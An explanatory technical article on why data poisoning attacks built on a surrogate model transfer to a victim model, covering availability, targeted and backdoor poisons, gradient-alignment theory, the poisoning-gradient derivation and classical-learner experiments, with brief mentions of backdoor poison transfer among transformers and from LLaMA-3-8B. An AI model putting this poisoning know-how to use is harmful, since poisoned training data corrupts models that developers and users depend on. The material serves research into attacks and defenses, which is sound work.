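# Why poisoning attacks transfer between surrogate and victim models

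## What it means for a poison to transfer

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the trained model makes mistakes the attacker wants. Developers are vulnerable to this because they gather more training data than anyone can check by hand. Open Images, a public image collection, holds about nine million samples (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020, *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*).

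Attackers rarely know which model someone will train on the data they have tampered with, so they build the poison against a *surrogate*, a model they have trained or downloaded themselves. The *victim* is the model that someone else later trains on the poisoned data. A poison built against the surrogate *transfers* if it also works on the victim. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that most poisoning attacks on unseen models up to then relied on surrogates.

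It is not obvious why poisons transfer, since the attacker tunes the poison to one set of weights (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the victim's training ends at a different set. Researchers have suggested similar gradients, features that different networks share, and simple patterns that almost any network would learn as explanations. Several of these ideas come from research on attacks against already trained models, and they may not hold when the victim trains on the poison.

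### Three goals of poisoning

An *availability poison* lowers the victim's overall accuracy on clean test data. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) attacked classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines. They added up to 125 crafted digits to a training set of 500 and measured how much the error on clean digits rose.

A *targeted poison* makes the victim misclassify one test input that the attacker has chosen but not altered. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the attacker makes faint changes to some training photographs of Labrador retrievers, and a network trained on them mistakes one particular photograph of an otter for a dog. Accuracy on other inputs barely changes, so the developer's usual checks will not reveal the attack.

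A *backdoor* is a behaviour that the victim learns from the poison and shows only when the input contains a trigger pattern. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to identify anyone with a certain symbol on their shirt. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the test input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both.

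Many of these attacks are *clean-label*, meaning that the labels on the poison still look correct to a human. NIST defines a clean-label attack as one in which the attacker controls the images but not their labels. In the luggage-scanner scenario of Geiping and colleagues, a human reviews the whole training set, sees nothing wrong with the altered images and labels them correctly.

An *evasion attack* leaves the training data alone and changes a test input to fool a model that is already trained. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) explain how this differs from targeted poisoning in terms of the decision boundary, the line that separates the inputs a model puts in one class from those it puts in another. Evasion moves the input across a fixed boundary, while targeted poisoning moves the boundary so that an unchanged input falls on the other side.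 Work on evasion also uses the word "transfer". In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), *transferability* means that an altered input built on a surrogate also causes a mistake in a distinct model. That model's weights are fixed before the attack begins, whereas a poisoning victim is trained afterwards and the poison helps determine its weights.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. In the notation of Geiping and colleagues, slightly simplified, the attacker looks for a set of changes $\Delta$ to the training images that solves

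$$\min_{\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta(\Delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\Delta) \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta).$$

The right-hand side is ordinary training. The developer has $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, some of them altered by $\Delta_i$, and searches for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $\ell$ (a measure of error). The left-hand side is the attacker's objective, which depends on the trained weights. For a targeted poison, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on the target image with the attacker's false label. For an availability poison, the attacker instead maximises the loss on clean data held back from training.

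$\Delta$ affects the attacker's objective only through training. To learn exactly what a small change to one poison image does, the attacker would have to retrain the model or differentiate through the whole training run. Demontis and colleagues could do this calculation for simple classifiers. Geiping and colleagues call direct optimisation intractable for deep networks, so attacks on those networks use approximations.

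Transfer matters because the attacker and the developer solve different versions of the right-hand side. The attacker uses the surrogate's data, architecture and starting weights, and the developer uses the victim's. A poison transfers if a $\Delta$ that is good for the surrogate's version is also good for the victim's. Deep networks complicate this because many different sets of weights fit the training data about equally well, and the random starting weights affect which set a given run reaches.

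The attacker works under two limits, without which the attack would be trivial. The *perturbation bound* $\varepsilon$ caps how much any pixel may change, commonly at 8 or 16 of the 255 brightness levels, or roughly 3% or 6% of the full range. The *poison budget* caps the share of training images that the attacker may alter. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images, so a budget of 1% means 500 of them. Geiping and colleagues compromised a network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, by altering 0.1% of them within a bound of 8.

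Success rates can vary with the size of the training set even when the percentage poisoned is fixed. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoned share at 1% while varying the size of the training set, and found no consistent trend in success rates. The bound matters as well. Every attack they tested was weaker at 8 levels than in its original set-up, and some of the original set-ups allowed changes large enough to visibly damage the supposedly clean images. Success rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if bound, budget and dataset size all match.

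### What surrogate and victim may not share

Suciu and colleagues classify an attacker's limitations by how much the attacker knows about the data's *features*, the learning *algorithm* and the training *instances*, and by how much *leverage* the attacker has, meaning which features the attacker can change. They were partly concerned with malware detectors, whose makers keep some features secret. For image classifiers, the features are just pixels, so the mismatches that matter are not about features.

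The surrogate's training data can differ from the victim's. Demontis and colleagues assume an attacker who collects a separate dataset, ideally from the same source as the victim's, and trains the surrogate on it.

When the victim is trained from scratch, its random initialization almost always differs from the surrogate's. In the setting Geiping and colleagues call gray-box, the attacker knows the victim's architecture but not its initial weights, batch order or random image augmentation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, call their attacker white-box, or fully informed, but they also test each poison on eight networks with new random weights. Even a very well-informed attacker therefore depends on transfer between initializations, and papers use the usual labels for the attacker's knowledge inconsistently.

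Using a surrogate whose architecture differs from the victim's weakens some attacks much more than others. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) reports a backdoor on CIFAR-10 for which surrogates with other architectures and optimizers came within 3.28% of the result from a matching surrogate. For backdoors in text classifiers, *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) found strong transfer among three transformers (the design behind current language models) and generally weaker transfer to them from an LSTM, an older design. Transfer was much worse for the two targeted attacks and one image backdoor that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. All three succeeded less than 20% of the time on architectures other than the surrogate's.

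Transfer also depends on the training recipe, meaning the optimizer, the learning rate, and whether the developer randomly flips and crops the images. Two targeted attacks succeeded 92% and 88% of the time in their original set-ups, but 51% and 19% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues added such flips and crops.

The last difference is how much of the victim the poison can influence. A *from-scratch victim* starts from random weights and learns everything from the poisoned data. A *fine-tuned victim* starts from a network already trained on other data. Often the developer freezes that network's *feature extractor*, the layers that turn an image into a vector, and trains only a final layer on top. If the attacker has downloaded the same frozen extractor, they know most of the victim's weights before training starts. The developer may instead train all the layers, which falls somewhere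 between freezing the extractor and training from scratch.

In the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10 when the victim used the same extractor as the attacker, in 8.5% when it used an extractor with a different architecture, and in 2.3% when the victim trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 100%, 10.5% and 44%, so from-scratch victims are not always the hardest to poison. However, the from-scratch victim there had the surrogate's architecture, and the 44% is based on only 25 trials.

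Results like these may explain a disagreement in the literature. Cinà and colleagues wrote in 2022 that surrogate-built attacks transfer with high probability under mild conditions. Xu and colleagues, citing the benchmark, write that the performance of such attacks drops severely. Both claims can be accurate if they describe different poisons and victims.

### Three gradients with similar names

A gradient gives the direction in which changing some set of numbers raises a quantity fastest. Work on transfer uses three of them.

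| Name | What changes | What responds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input gradient | the pixels of one input; the weights stay fixed | the model's loss on that input |
| Poisoning gradient | the pixels of one poison image | the attacker's objective, after the model has retrained on the changed image |
| Parameter gradient | the weights | the loss on some given examples |

Training descends the parameter gradient. Evasion attacks follow the input gradient, which takes little computation. The poisoning gradient also includes a term for how changing the poison image changes the trained weights, and this term takes most of the computation.

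*Gradient alignment* is the cosine of the angle between two gradients $g$ and $h$:

$$\cos(g,h) = \frac{g^{\top}h}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}.$$

The cosine between two gradients equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. But researchers apply it to different pairs. Demontis and colleagues compare two models by computing the same gradient on the surrogate and the victim. They use input gradients for evasion and poisoning gradients for poisoning. A high cosine means that a change that helps the attacker on the surrogate should also help on the victim.

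Geiping and colleagues compare the parameter gradients of two *losses* on one model: the loss on the poison images with their correct labels, and the loss on the target image with its false label. When the cosine similarity between these gradients is high, a training step on the poison also pushes the model towards misclassifying the target. The similarity is measured on the surrogate at its current weights, so it does not show whether the alignment persists at the weights that a victim passes through.

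### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers usually measure a targeted poison's transfer by its average success rate over newly trained victims. Geiping and colleagues draw ten random cases, each a target image with a false label, build one poison for each, train eight new networks on every poisoned dataset, and count how often the networks give the target the false label. The eight victims in a case share one poison, so their results are not independent, and the standard error exceeds 12 percentage points in some experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues run 100 trials for most tests, which keeps the standard error to at most 5 points. For backdoors, researchers measure the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the victim puts in the attacker's class.

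These averages depend heavily on the choice of targets. Xu and colleagues ran 900 attacks on CIFAR-10, pairing 100 images of aeroplanes with each of the nine false labels, and found an average success rate of 78.94%. But 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in every trial, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials. Results varied this much even though the surrogate and victim had the same architecture, so a surrogate tested on a few easy targets could look much better than it is.

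The natural measure for an availability poison is the accuracy the victim loses, or equivalently its test error after poisoning. A targeted attacker also cares about the poisoned model's accuracy, but wants it unchanged. Suciu and colleagues divide the poisoned model's performance by a clean model's, and a stealthy targeted attack should keep this ratio close to 1.

None of these figures distinguishes a poison that transfers badly from a victim that is hard to poison. To separate the two, Demontis and colleagues divide the victim's test error under a surrogate-built poison by its test error under a poison built with full knowledge of the victim. A ratio of 1 means that the attacker lost nothing by using a surrogate. In some of their poisoning experiments the ratio exceeded 1, which they attribute to smoother surrogates, on which the search for a good poison is less likely to get stuck. A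 victim-built poison is therefore not necessarily the most damaging one. Because the ratio uses total error, a poison with no effect can still score above 0. If an unpoisoned victim errs on 5% of test images and a victim-built poison raises that to 25%, a surrogate-built poison with no effect would score 0.2.

Recent work on language models sometimes uses another baseline, randomly chosen poison sets. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), a study of backdoors, selects sets of poison examples using a single model, LLaMA-3-8B, and tests ten of these sets, unchanged, on nine other models. It then divides each victim's loss on triggered inputs by the average loss for random sets. Many of the selected sets beat random choice for two of the three behaviours tested, and results for the third were more mixed. This ratio shows whether selecting poisons on the surrogate works better than choosing them at random,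 but not how much better the attacker would have done with access to the victim.

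## Gradient size, gradient alignment and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for how much an attack built on a surrogate raises the victim's loss. They derived it first for evasion, where the victim's weights stay fixed, and then adapted it to availability poisons. The formula contains the size of the victim's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's gradient. They added a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, to cover a problem the formula leaves out.

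### The formula for evasion

Consider a test input $x$ with correct label $y$, a victim with weights $\theta$ and a surrogate with weights $\hat\theta$. The attacker uses the surrogate to choose a change $\hat\delta$, adds it to $x$, and hopes that the victim's loss on the result will be high. For a small change, the victim's loss is close to a straight line:

$$\ell(x+\hat\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\;\approx\;\ell(x,y;\theta)+\hat\delta^{\top}g,\qquad g=\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta).$$

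Here $g$ is the victim's input gradient, so the attack adds about $\hat\delta^{\top}g$ to the victim's loss. The attacker does not know $g$ and works instead with $\hat g$, the surrogate's input gradient at the same input. Suppose that the change may have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, where length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Under the same straight-line approximation, the best change for the surrogate uses the whole budget and points along $\hat g$:

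$$\hat\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}.$$

Substituting this change into the victim's loss gives the increase

$$\Delta\ell\;=\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}\;=\;\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\,\cos(\hat g,g).$$

The victim's loss therefore rises by the product of the budget, the size of the victim's gradient, and the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. An attacker who knew the victim's weights would follow $g$, and the cosine would be 1, so the cosine is the fraction of that attacker's gain that an attacker using a surrogate gets.

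For evasion, Demontis and colleagues define the loss as the classifier's score multiplied by minus the label, with labels of +1 and −1. With a linear classifier, this loss is linear in the input, so the formula is exact for any budget as long as the pixels stay within their allowed range. The gradient is then the same at every input up to its sign, and the cosine compares the two models' weight vectors. For other classifiers, the formula is an approximation. It also treats the attack as a single step from the original input, although in practice the attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

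### An example with two pixels

Suppose an input has only two pixels and the budget is 0.5. The surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the victim's is (4, 3), so both have length 5. The attacker divides (3, 4) by its length and multiplies by the budget, which gives the change (0.3, 0.4). The victim's loss rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4. An attacker with full knowledge would use (0.4, 0.3) and raise the loss by 2.5. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 2.4 / 2.5 = 0.96, so the increase is 4% smaller with the surrogate than with full knowledge.

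If the victim's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the same attack changes the victim's loss by 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. The surrogate's loss still rises by 2.5, so testing the attack on the surrogate would not reveal the failure.

The limit on the change affects these results. Under a cap on each pixel, the attacker's best change moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction of the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Demontis and colleagues also attacked malware detectors under a cap on the sum of all changes. Under that cap, the best change puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient. The same two gradients give different gains under each limit:

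| Limit of 0.5 on | Change chosen on the surrogate | Gain if the victim's gradient is (4, 3) | Gain if it is (4, −3) | Gain with full knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| total length | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| each pixel | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| sum of changes | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2 |

The cosine is the exact share of the gain only when the limit is on the total length of the perturbation. Other limits need slightly different measures of alignment. When the gradients are at right angles, for example, an attack with a cap on each pixel still raises the victim's loss a little, while an attack with a cap on the sum of the changes lowers it.

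### Gradient size, $S$

The first measure is the size of the victim's input gradient:

$$S(x,y)=\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\rVert.$$

$S$ does not depend on the surrogate, so a victim with a large $S$ should be easy to attack from any reasonably aligned surrogate, using only small changes to the input. Demontis and colleagues connect $S$ to complexity, a learner's capacity to fit its training data. Developers can lower complexity through *regularization*, commonly a penalty on large weights during training. Strongly regularized models tend to be smoother functions with smaller gradients, so the theory predicts that they are more robust.

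This prediction holds only when both models come from the same learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues point out that each algorithm has its own settings for complexity, such as the number of neurons in a network, and that these settings have no common scale. Different algorithms also produce scores on different scales. Multiplying a classifier's score by ten leaves its decisions unchanged but makes its gradient ten times as large. An attack then raises the loss ten times as much, but it also needs ten times the increase to change the decision. Comparing $S$ across algorithms may therefore not show which one's decisions change more easily. In the evasion experiments on handwritten digits, a weakly regularized logistic regression had the largest $S$ but was not the most vulnerable classifier.

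Comparing models that use the same algorithm reduces this problem but does not remove it, because weaker regularization also allows larger scores. Demontis and colleagues therefore chose high- and low-complexity versions of each classifier that had similar accuracy on clean data, and measured test error under attack as well as loss.

### Gradient alignment, $R$

The second measure is the cosine from the formula:

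$$R(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\hat\theta),\;\nabla_x\,\ell(x,y;\theta)\big).$$

$R$ stays the same when either model's score is multiplied by a positive number, so researchers can use it to compare surrogates from different algorithms. If a neural network has a higher $R$ with some victim than a linear classifier does, the theory predicts that attacks built on the network will transfer better to that victim. Researchers can compute $R$ quickly because they do not have to run an attack, but an attacker usually cannot compute it because it requires the victim's gradient.

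$R$ gives only the share of the possible damage, so predicting the damage requires both $R$ and $S$. If the victim's gradient in the example were (0.04, 0.03), $R$ would still be 0.96, but the attack would raise the loss by just 0.024.

### Loss variability, $V$

The third measure is the variance of the surrogate's loss at an attack point when the surrogate's training set $\mathcal D$ is redrawn from the same source:

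$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\ell(x,y;\hat\theta)\big]^2.$$

Suppose an attacker trains three surrogates, each on a different sample of data. If all three have a loss of 2 at the attack point, $V$ is 0. If the losses are 0, 2 and 4, the average is still 2, but $V$ is about 2.7. Demontis and colleagues estimated $V$ from ten training sets.

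When $V$ is high, the attack may depend on accidents of the surrogate's training data. The loss of a complex model can have many small peaks, and an attack that follows the gradient uphill stops at the first one it reaches. The victim, or a surrogate trained on a different sample, may not have a peak there. The theory therefore predicts that attacks transfer better from surrogates with low $V$, which tend to be the more strongly regularized ones. Like $S$, $V$ depends on the scale of the scores (multiplying them by ten multiplies $V$ by a hundred), so it is comparable only within one learning algorithm.

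Unlike $S$ and $R$, $V$ is not derived from the formula, which treats the loss as linear. A linear loss has no local peaks where an attack could get stuck. A high $V$ plausibly indicates poor transfer, but the theory does not specify how much transfer falls for a given rise in $V$.

### How curvature weakens the link between alignment and transfer

Later work on evasion replaced the straight-line approximation with bounds that account for curvature. *TRS* (2021) assumes that a model's input gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, so a small $\beta$ means a smooth model. The straight-line estimate of the loss is wrong by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, which is $\beta/8$ for the example's budget of 0.5. If $\beta$ is 1, the attack with an estimated gain of 2.4 actually gains between 2.275 and 2.525. If $\beta$ is 20, the error could be as large as 2.5, which equals the full-knowledge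 gain. An attack on the victim with gradient (4, −3) might then do serious damage even though the cosine is zero.

This is why *TRS* concludes that gradients at right angles prevent transfer only if the models are also smooth. It also proves a lower bound on the probability of transfer. This bound rises with the smallest cosine between the gradients over all inputs, so a single badly aligned input can make the guarantee useless even if average alignment is high.

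Two studies from 2026 suggest that $R$ at the original input can be a poor predictor. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) found no significant correlation between the average cosine and the damage that transferred attacks did. Transferred attacks affected even some victims that were no better aligned with the surrogates than random directions would be. The study is weak evidence against the theory, however, because it compared only a few models and its authors came to suspect that a flaw in their surrogate had distorted the damage figures.

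*The Scissors Effect* (2026) examined deep networks on 500 ImageNet images, using attacks that randomly resize the image while constructing the perturbation. Resizing changed the outcome for some images, but gradient alignment at the original image did not distinguish them from the rest. Measurements of alignment and the victim's loss at every step of the attack showed a partial association, with a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variance. The gradient apparently changes enough during the attack that alignment at the start is a poor guide to the outcome for a single image.

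Smoothing a surrogate can also make its gradients less aligned with the victim's. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied surrogates trained on inputs altered to raise the loss (adversarial training). Slight alterations made attacks transfer better than they did from ordinary surrogates, but larger ones eventually made transfer worse. With more adversarial training, the surrogates kept getting smoother while their gradients became less similar to the victim's. Zhang and colleagues say that this partly conflicts with Demontis and colleagues' finding that smoother surrogates are better on average. There is no agreed theory even for evasion, and the overview in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) also lists explanations based on how well the surrogate generalises and how flat its loss is.

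### Replacing the test loss with the loss after retraining

For an availability poison, let $x_p$ be the training point that the attacker changes, $L(\theta)$ the loss on a clean validation set, and $J(x_p,\theta)$ the objective that training minimises, including any regularization. Training on the poisoned data produces the weights

$$\theta^{*}(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\,J(x_p,\theta).$$

Demontis and colleagues then repeat the argument for evasion, using the validation loss after retraining in place of the loss on one test input:

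$$L\big(\theta^{*}(x_p+\hat\delta)\big)\;\approx\;L\big(\theta^{*}(x_p)\big)+\hat\delta^{\top}h.$$

Here $h$ is the victim's poisoning gradient and $\hat h$ is the surrogate's. Moving the poison point a distance $\varepsilon$ along $\hat h$ raises the victim's validation loss after retraining by about $\varepsilon\lVert h\rVert\cos(\hat h,h)$. For poisoning, $S$ is the size of $h$, $R$ is the cosine between $\hat h$ and $h$, and $V$ is the variance of the surrogate's validation loss. For example, if a two-pixel poison image has gradients $\hat h=(3,4)$ and $h=(4,3)$, a change of length $\varepsilon=0.5$ raises the victim's loss by about 2.4.

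The formula measures this gain relative to a victim already trained on the unmodified poison point, which may itself do damage. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), the attack starts from a copy of a training example with the wrong label. The formula therefore includes what the attacker gains by optimising the point, but not the initial damage from the mislabelled copy.

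### Deriving the poisoning gradient

The derivation of $h$ in Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, starts from the chain rule:

$$h=\nabla_{x_p}L+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial x_p}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta L.$$

The unknown part is $\partial\theta^{*}/\partial x_p$, the change in the trained weights when the poison point moves. When training has reached a minimum, the gradient of its objective with respect to the weights is zero:

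$$\nabla_\theta J\big(x_p,\theta^{*}(x_p)\big)=0.$$

This is the *stationarity condition*. It must hold before and after the attacker moves the poison point, provided that the model retrains fully each time. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as $x_p$ changes, and so its derivative with respect to $x_p$ is zero too:

$$\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J+\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^{*}}{\partial x_p}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla^2_\theta J=0.$$

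Solving for the change in the weights and putting it into the chain rule gives the poisoning gradient:

$$h=\nabla_{x_p}L\;-\;\big(\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J\big)\,\big(\nabla^2_\theta J\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

The first term, $\nabla_{x_p}L$, is the *direct effect* of the poison point on the validation loss with the weights held fixed. It is usually zero because the clean validation set does not contain the poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues note an exception for some support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that can store part of their training data and compare new inputs with it. If the poison is one of the stored points, moving it changes the predictions directly.

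The *mixed derivative*, $\nabla_{x_p}\nabla_\theta J$, describes how the poison point's pull on the weights during training changes as the point moves. The *Hessian*, $\nabla^2_\theta J$, measures how sharply the training objective curves in each direction of weight space, and multiplying by its inverse converts the change in pull into a movement of the weights. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) describes the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. The weights move much more in directions where the other points' losses barely change than in directions where those losses would rise steeply. The last factor, $\nabla_\theta L$, is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights, and it determines how much their movement raises that loss.

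A model with a single weight shows how these factors combine. The training data are ten numbers, one of them poisoned. Training picks the weight $\theta$ that minimizes half the sum of squared distances to these numbers, which is their average. The mixed derivative is −1 and the Hessian is 10, so increasing the poisoned number by 1 increases the weight by 1/10. If the validation loss rises by 2 for each unit increase in the weight, the poisoning gradient is 0.2. Adding the penalty $5\theta^2$ to the training objective raises the Hessian to 20, so the same change shifts the weight by only 1/20. In this model, stronger regularization makes the weight less sensitive to the poison, in line with the prediction that strongly regularized victims have a smaller $S$ for poisoning as well as for evasion.

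The surrogate and the victim may have different numbers of weights, so their mixed derivatives and Hessians may have different shapes. But the poisoning gradient has one entry for each pixel of the poison image for either model, so $R$ is well defined even between, say, a linear classifier and an SVM with a curved boundary.

Koh and Liang derived the same indirect term differently. They estimated how a model's loss on a test input would change if one training point were altered slightly, approximating the retrained weights without retraining. In a related check, they removed individual digits from the training set of a logistic regression and retrained it each time. The actual changes in test loss closely matched their predictions.

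### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes a small change to the poison point. The validation loss after retraining is generally a curved function of the poison point, even for simple classifiers, so a gradient computed at the start may be wrong further away. The poisoning gradient that Biggio and colleagues derived for SVMs has a stricter limit, because it holds only while the same training points determine the decision boundary. They therefore moved the poison point by a small fixed step and recomputed the SVM after every step. In their example runs, a single poison point among about 100 training digits raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, so gradients that are accurate only nearby can still guide a damaging attack.

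The derivation also assumes that training has a unique minimum. Otherwise, $\theta^{*}(x_p)$ is not well defined, and retraining after a tiny change could produce quite different weights. Strictly convex objectives, which curve upwards in every direction, have at most one minimum. Common models with such objectives include ridge regression and regularized logistic regression. Deep networks have many minima, which is one of the main reasons to doubt that the theory applies to them.

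The Hessian must also be invertible, because if the training objective is completely flat in some direction, the stationarity condition does not determine how far the weights move in that direction. Regularization helps here too. In the logistic regression that Demontis and colleagues attack, the penalty adds an identity matrix to the weights' part of the Hessian, which makes that part invertible for any training data.

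The stationarity condition holds exactly only if training reaches the minimum. Real training stops earlier, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that the computed gradient can then be too imprecise. The Hessian is also hard to invert for large networks. Direct inversion takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, and for a network with a million weights the matrix has a trillion entries. Some approximations need less computation, including one by Muñoz-González and colleagues that traces a limited number of training steps backwards. Demontis and colleagues still considered efficient availability poisoning of neural networks an open problem. They built their poisons on SVMs, logistic regression and ridge classifiers, and used neural networks only as victims.

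## How complexity and regularization predict transfer in classical learners

The theory predicts that strongly regularized victims should be harmed less by poison because their gradients are smaller, and that strongly regularized surrogates should produce poisons that transfer better because their loss varies less. Demontis and colleagues tested both predictions on simple classifiers. The prediction about victims mostly held. The prediction about surrogates held for evasion, but for poisoning it held for only two of the four learning algorithms they used as surrogates.

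### How much regularization protects the victim

The main task, described earlier, was to tell handwritten eights from nines with 500 clean training digits. The attacker added at most 125 poisoned digits, or 20% of the enlarged training set. The attacker used 1,000 other digits to measure the damage while building the poison, and another 1,000 served as the test set. Demontis and colleagues repeated everything on ten random splits of the data and averaged the results.

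They attacked four learners: a linear SVM, logistic regression, a ridge classifier (a linear classifier fitted by least squares with a penalty on large weights), and an SVM with an RBF kernel, which can draw a curved boundary. Each was trained in a weakly and a strongly regularized version. Stronger regularization means a smaller $C$, or a larger $\alpha$ for the ridge classifier. The table gives the victims' test error when the attacker built the poison with full knowledge of the victim. Without poison, each of the eight misclassified 3–5% of test digits.

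| Victim | Setting (weak / strong regularization) | Error at 5% poison (weak / strong) | Error at 20% poison (weak / strong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | $C$ = 100 / 0.01 | 30% / 6% | 34% / 9% |
| Logistic regression | $C$ = 10 / 0.01 | 24% / 9% | 31% / 28% |
| Ridge classifier | $\alpha$ = 10 / 100 | 15% / 12% | 32% / 32% |
| RBF SVM | $C$ = 100 / 1 | 21% / 5% | 37% / 14% |

At 5% poison, the strongly regularized version of every learner did better, and all four differences were statistically significant. At 20%, the advantage was still large for the SVMs, but it was almost gone for logistic regression and completely gone for the ridge classifier. Regularization seems to have delayed the damage to these last two learners more than it prevented it.

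Strong regularization protects an SVM by limiting the weight it can give each training point. Demontis and colleagues note that the poisoning gradient is proportional to the weight of the poison point. The upper limit on that weight is $C$, which is 10,000 times lower for the strongly regularized linear SVM than for the weakly regularized one.

Strong regularization also protects the victim when the attacker uses a surrogate. At 20% poison, poisons from all eight surrogates did more damage to the weakly regularized version of each linear learner than to the strongly regularized one. The weakly regularized RBF SVM had a higher error than the strongly regularized one under poison from the four weakly regularized surrogates, but the same or a slightly lower error under poison from the four strongly regularized surrogates.

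### Matching the surrogate to the victim

Evasion attacks transferred better from the simpler surrogate to almost every victim. When the attacker could perturb a digit image by a norm of up to 2, attacks built on the strongly regularized linear SVM caused an average error of 69% across all victims, compared with 22% for attacks built on the weakly regularized one. Even when the victim was a weakly regularized linear SVM, the strongly regularized surrogate's attacks caused 80% error, compared with 27% for the weakly regularized surrogate's.

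The result was the opposite for poisoning. With the same two values of $C$ and 20% poison, attacks built on the strongly regularized SVM surrogate caused an average error of 6%, compared with 11% for the weakly regularized one. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the best surrogate for poisoning is usually one whose complexity matches the victim's. The next table shows this at 20% poison for surrogates and victims that use the same learning algorithm.

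| Learner | Weakly regularized victim: error from weak / strong surrogate | Strongly regularized victim: error from weak / strong surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear SVM | 29% / 10% | 6% / 9% |
| Logistic regression | 32% / 37% | 8% / 26% |
| Ridge classifier | 30% / 34% | 25% / 30% |
| RBF SVM | 42% / 10% | 4% / 13% |

The matching surrogate did more damage in six of the eight cases. The exceptions were the weakly regularized logistic regression and ridge victims, against which the strongly regularized surrogate did slightly better. Demontis and colleagues note this exception, reporting that strongly regularized logistic and ridge surrogates transferred well to linear classifiers in general. The mismatch reduced the damage most for the RBF SVMs. Against the weakly regularized RBF SVM, the strongly regularized surrogate caused 10% error instead of the 42% caused by the matching surrogate.

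Loss variability was therefore a poor predictor of transfer. Both weakly regularized SVM surrogates had more variable losses than the strongly regularized ones, yet their poisons transferred better on average. For logistic regression and ridge, the less variable surrogate was better, as the theory predicts. The differences were statistically significant for all four learners, so noise probably doesn't explain the conflict. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the validation loss after retraining is fairly stable for most of these classifiers. If so, regularization has little variability to remove, and alignment between surrogate and victim matters more.

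Gradient alignment predicted transfer much less well for poisoning than for evasion. Across pairs of surrogates and victims, Demontis and colleagues compared the cosine between the two models' gradients with the ratio of the error caused by surrogate-built attacks to the error caused by victim-built ones. The correlation was 0.91 for evasion on digits and 0.31 for poisoning, so alignment accounted for about 83% and 10% of the variance, respectively. Alignment predicted the shape of the poison better; its correlation with the similarity between surrogate-built and victim-built changes was 0.65.

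Some poisons built on a surrogate did more damage than poisons built on the victim itself. The clearest case is the strongly regularized linear SVM, whose error rose to only 9% under poison built on that SVM but to 26% under poison built on strongly regularized logistic regression. The 9% in the first table makes this victim look safer than it is. It was still less vulnerable than the weakly regularized linear SVM, whose error rose to 40% under the same logistic regression poison.

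Poisons built on weakly regularized SVMs were almost indistinguishable from the digits they started from, while those built on strongly regularized SVMs had large, visible changes. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to local peaks in the attacker's objective, which lie closer to the starting digit when the surrogate is complex.

### The same experiment on faces

The second dataset was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), which contains photographs of famous people. The classifiers had to separate 530 photographs of the most photographed person from 758 of five others. Each training set had only 300 images. The clean error was higher than on digits, at 13–17% for the eight classifiers that also served as surrogates.

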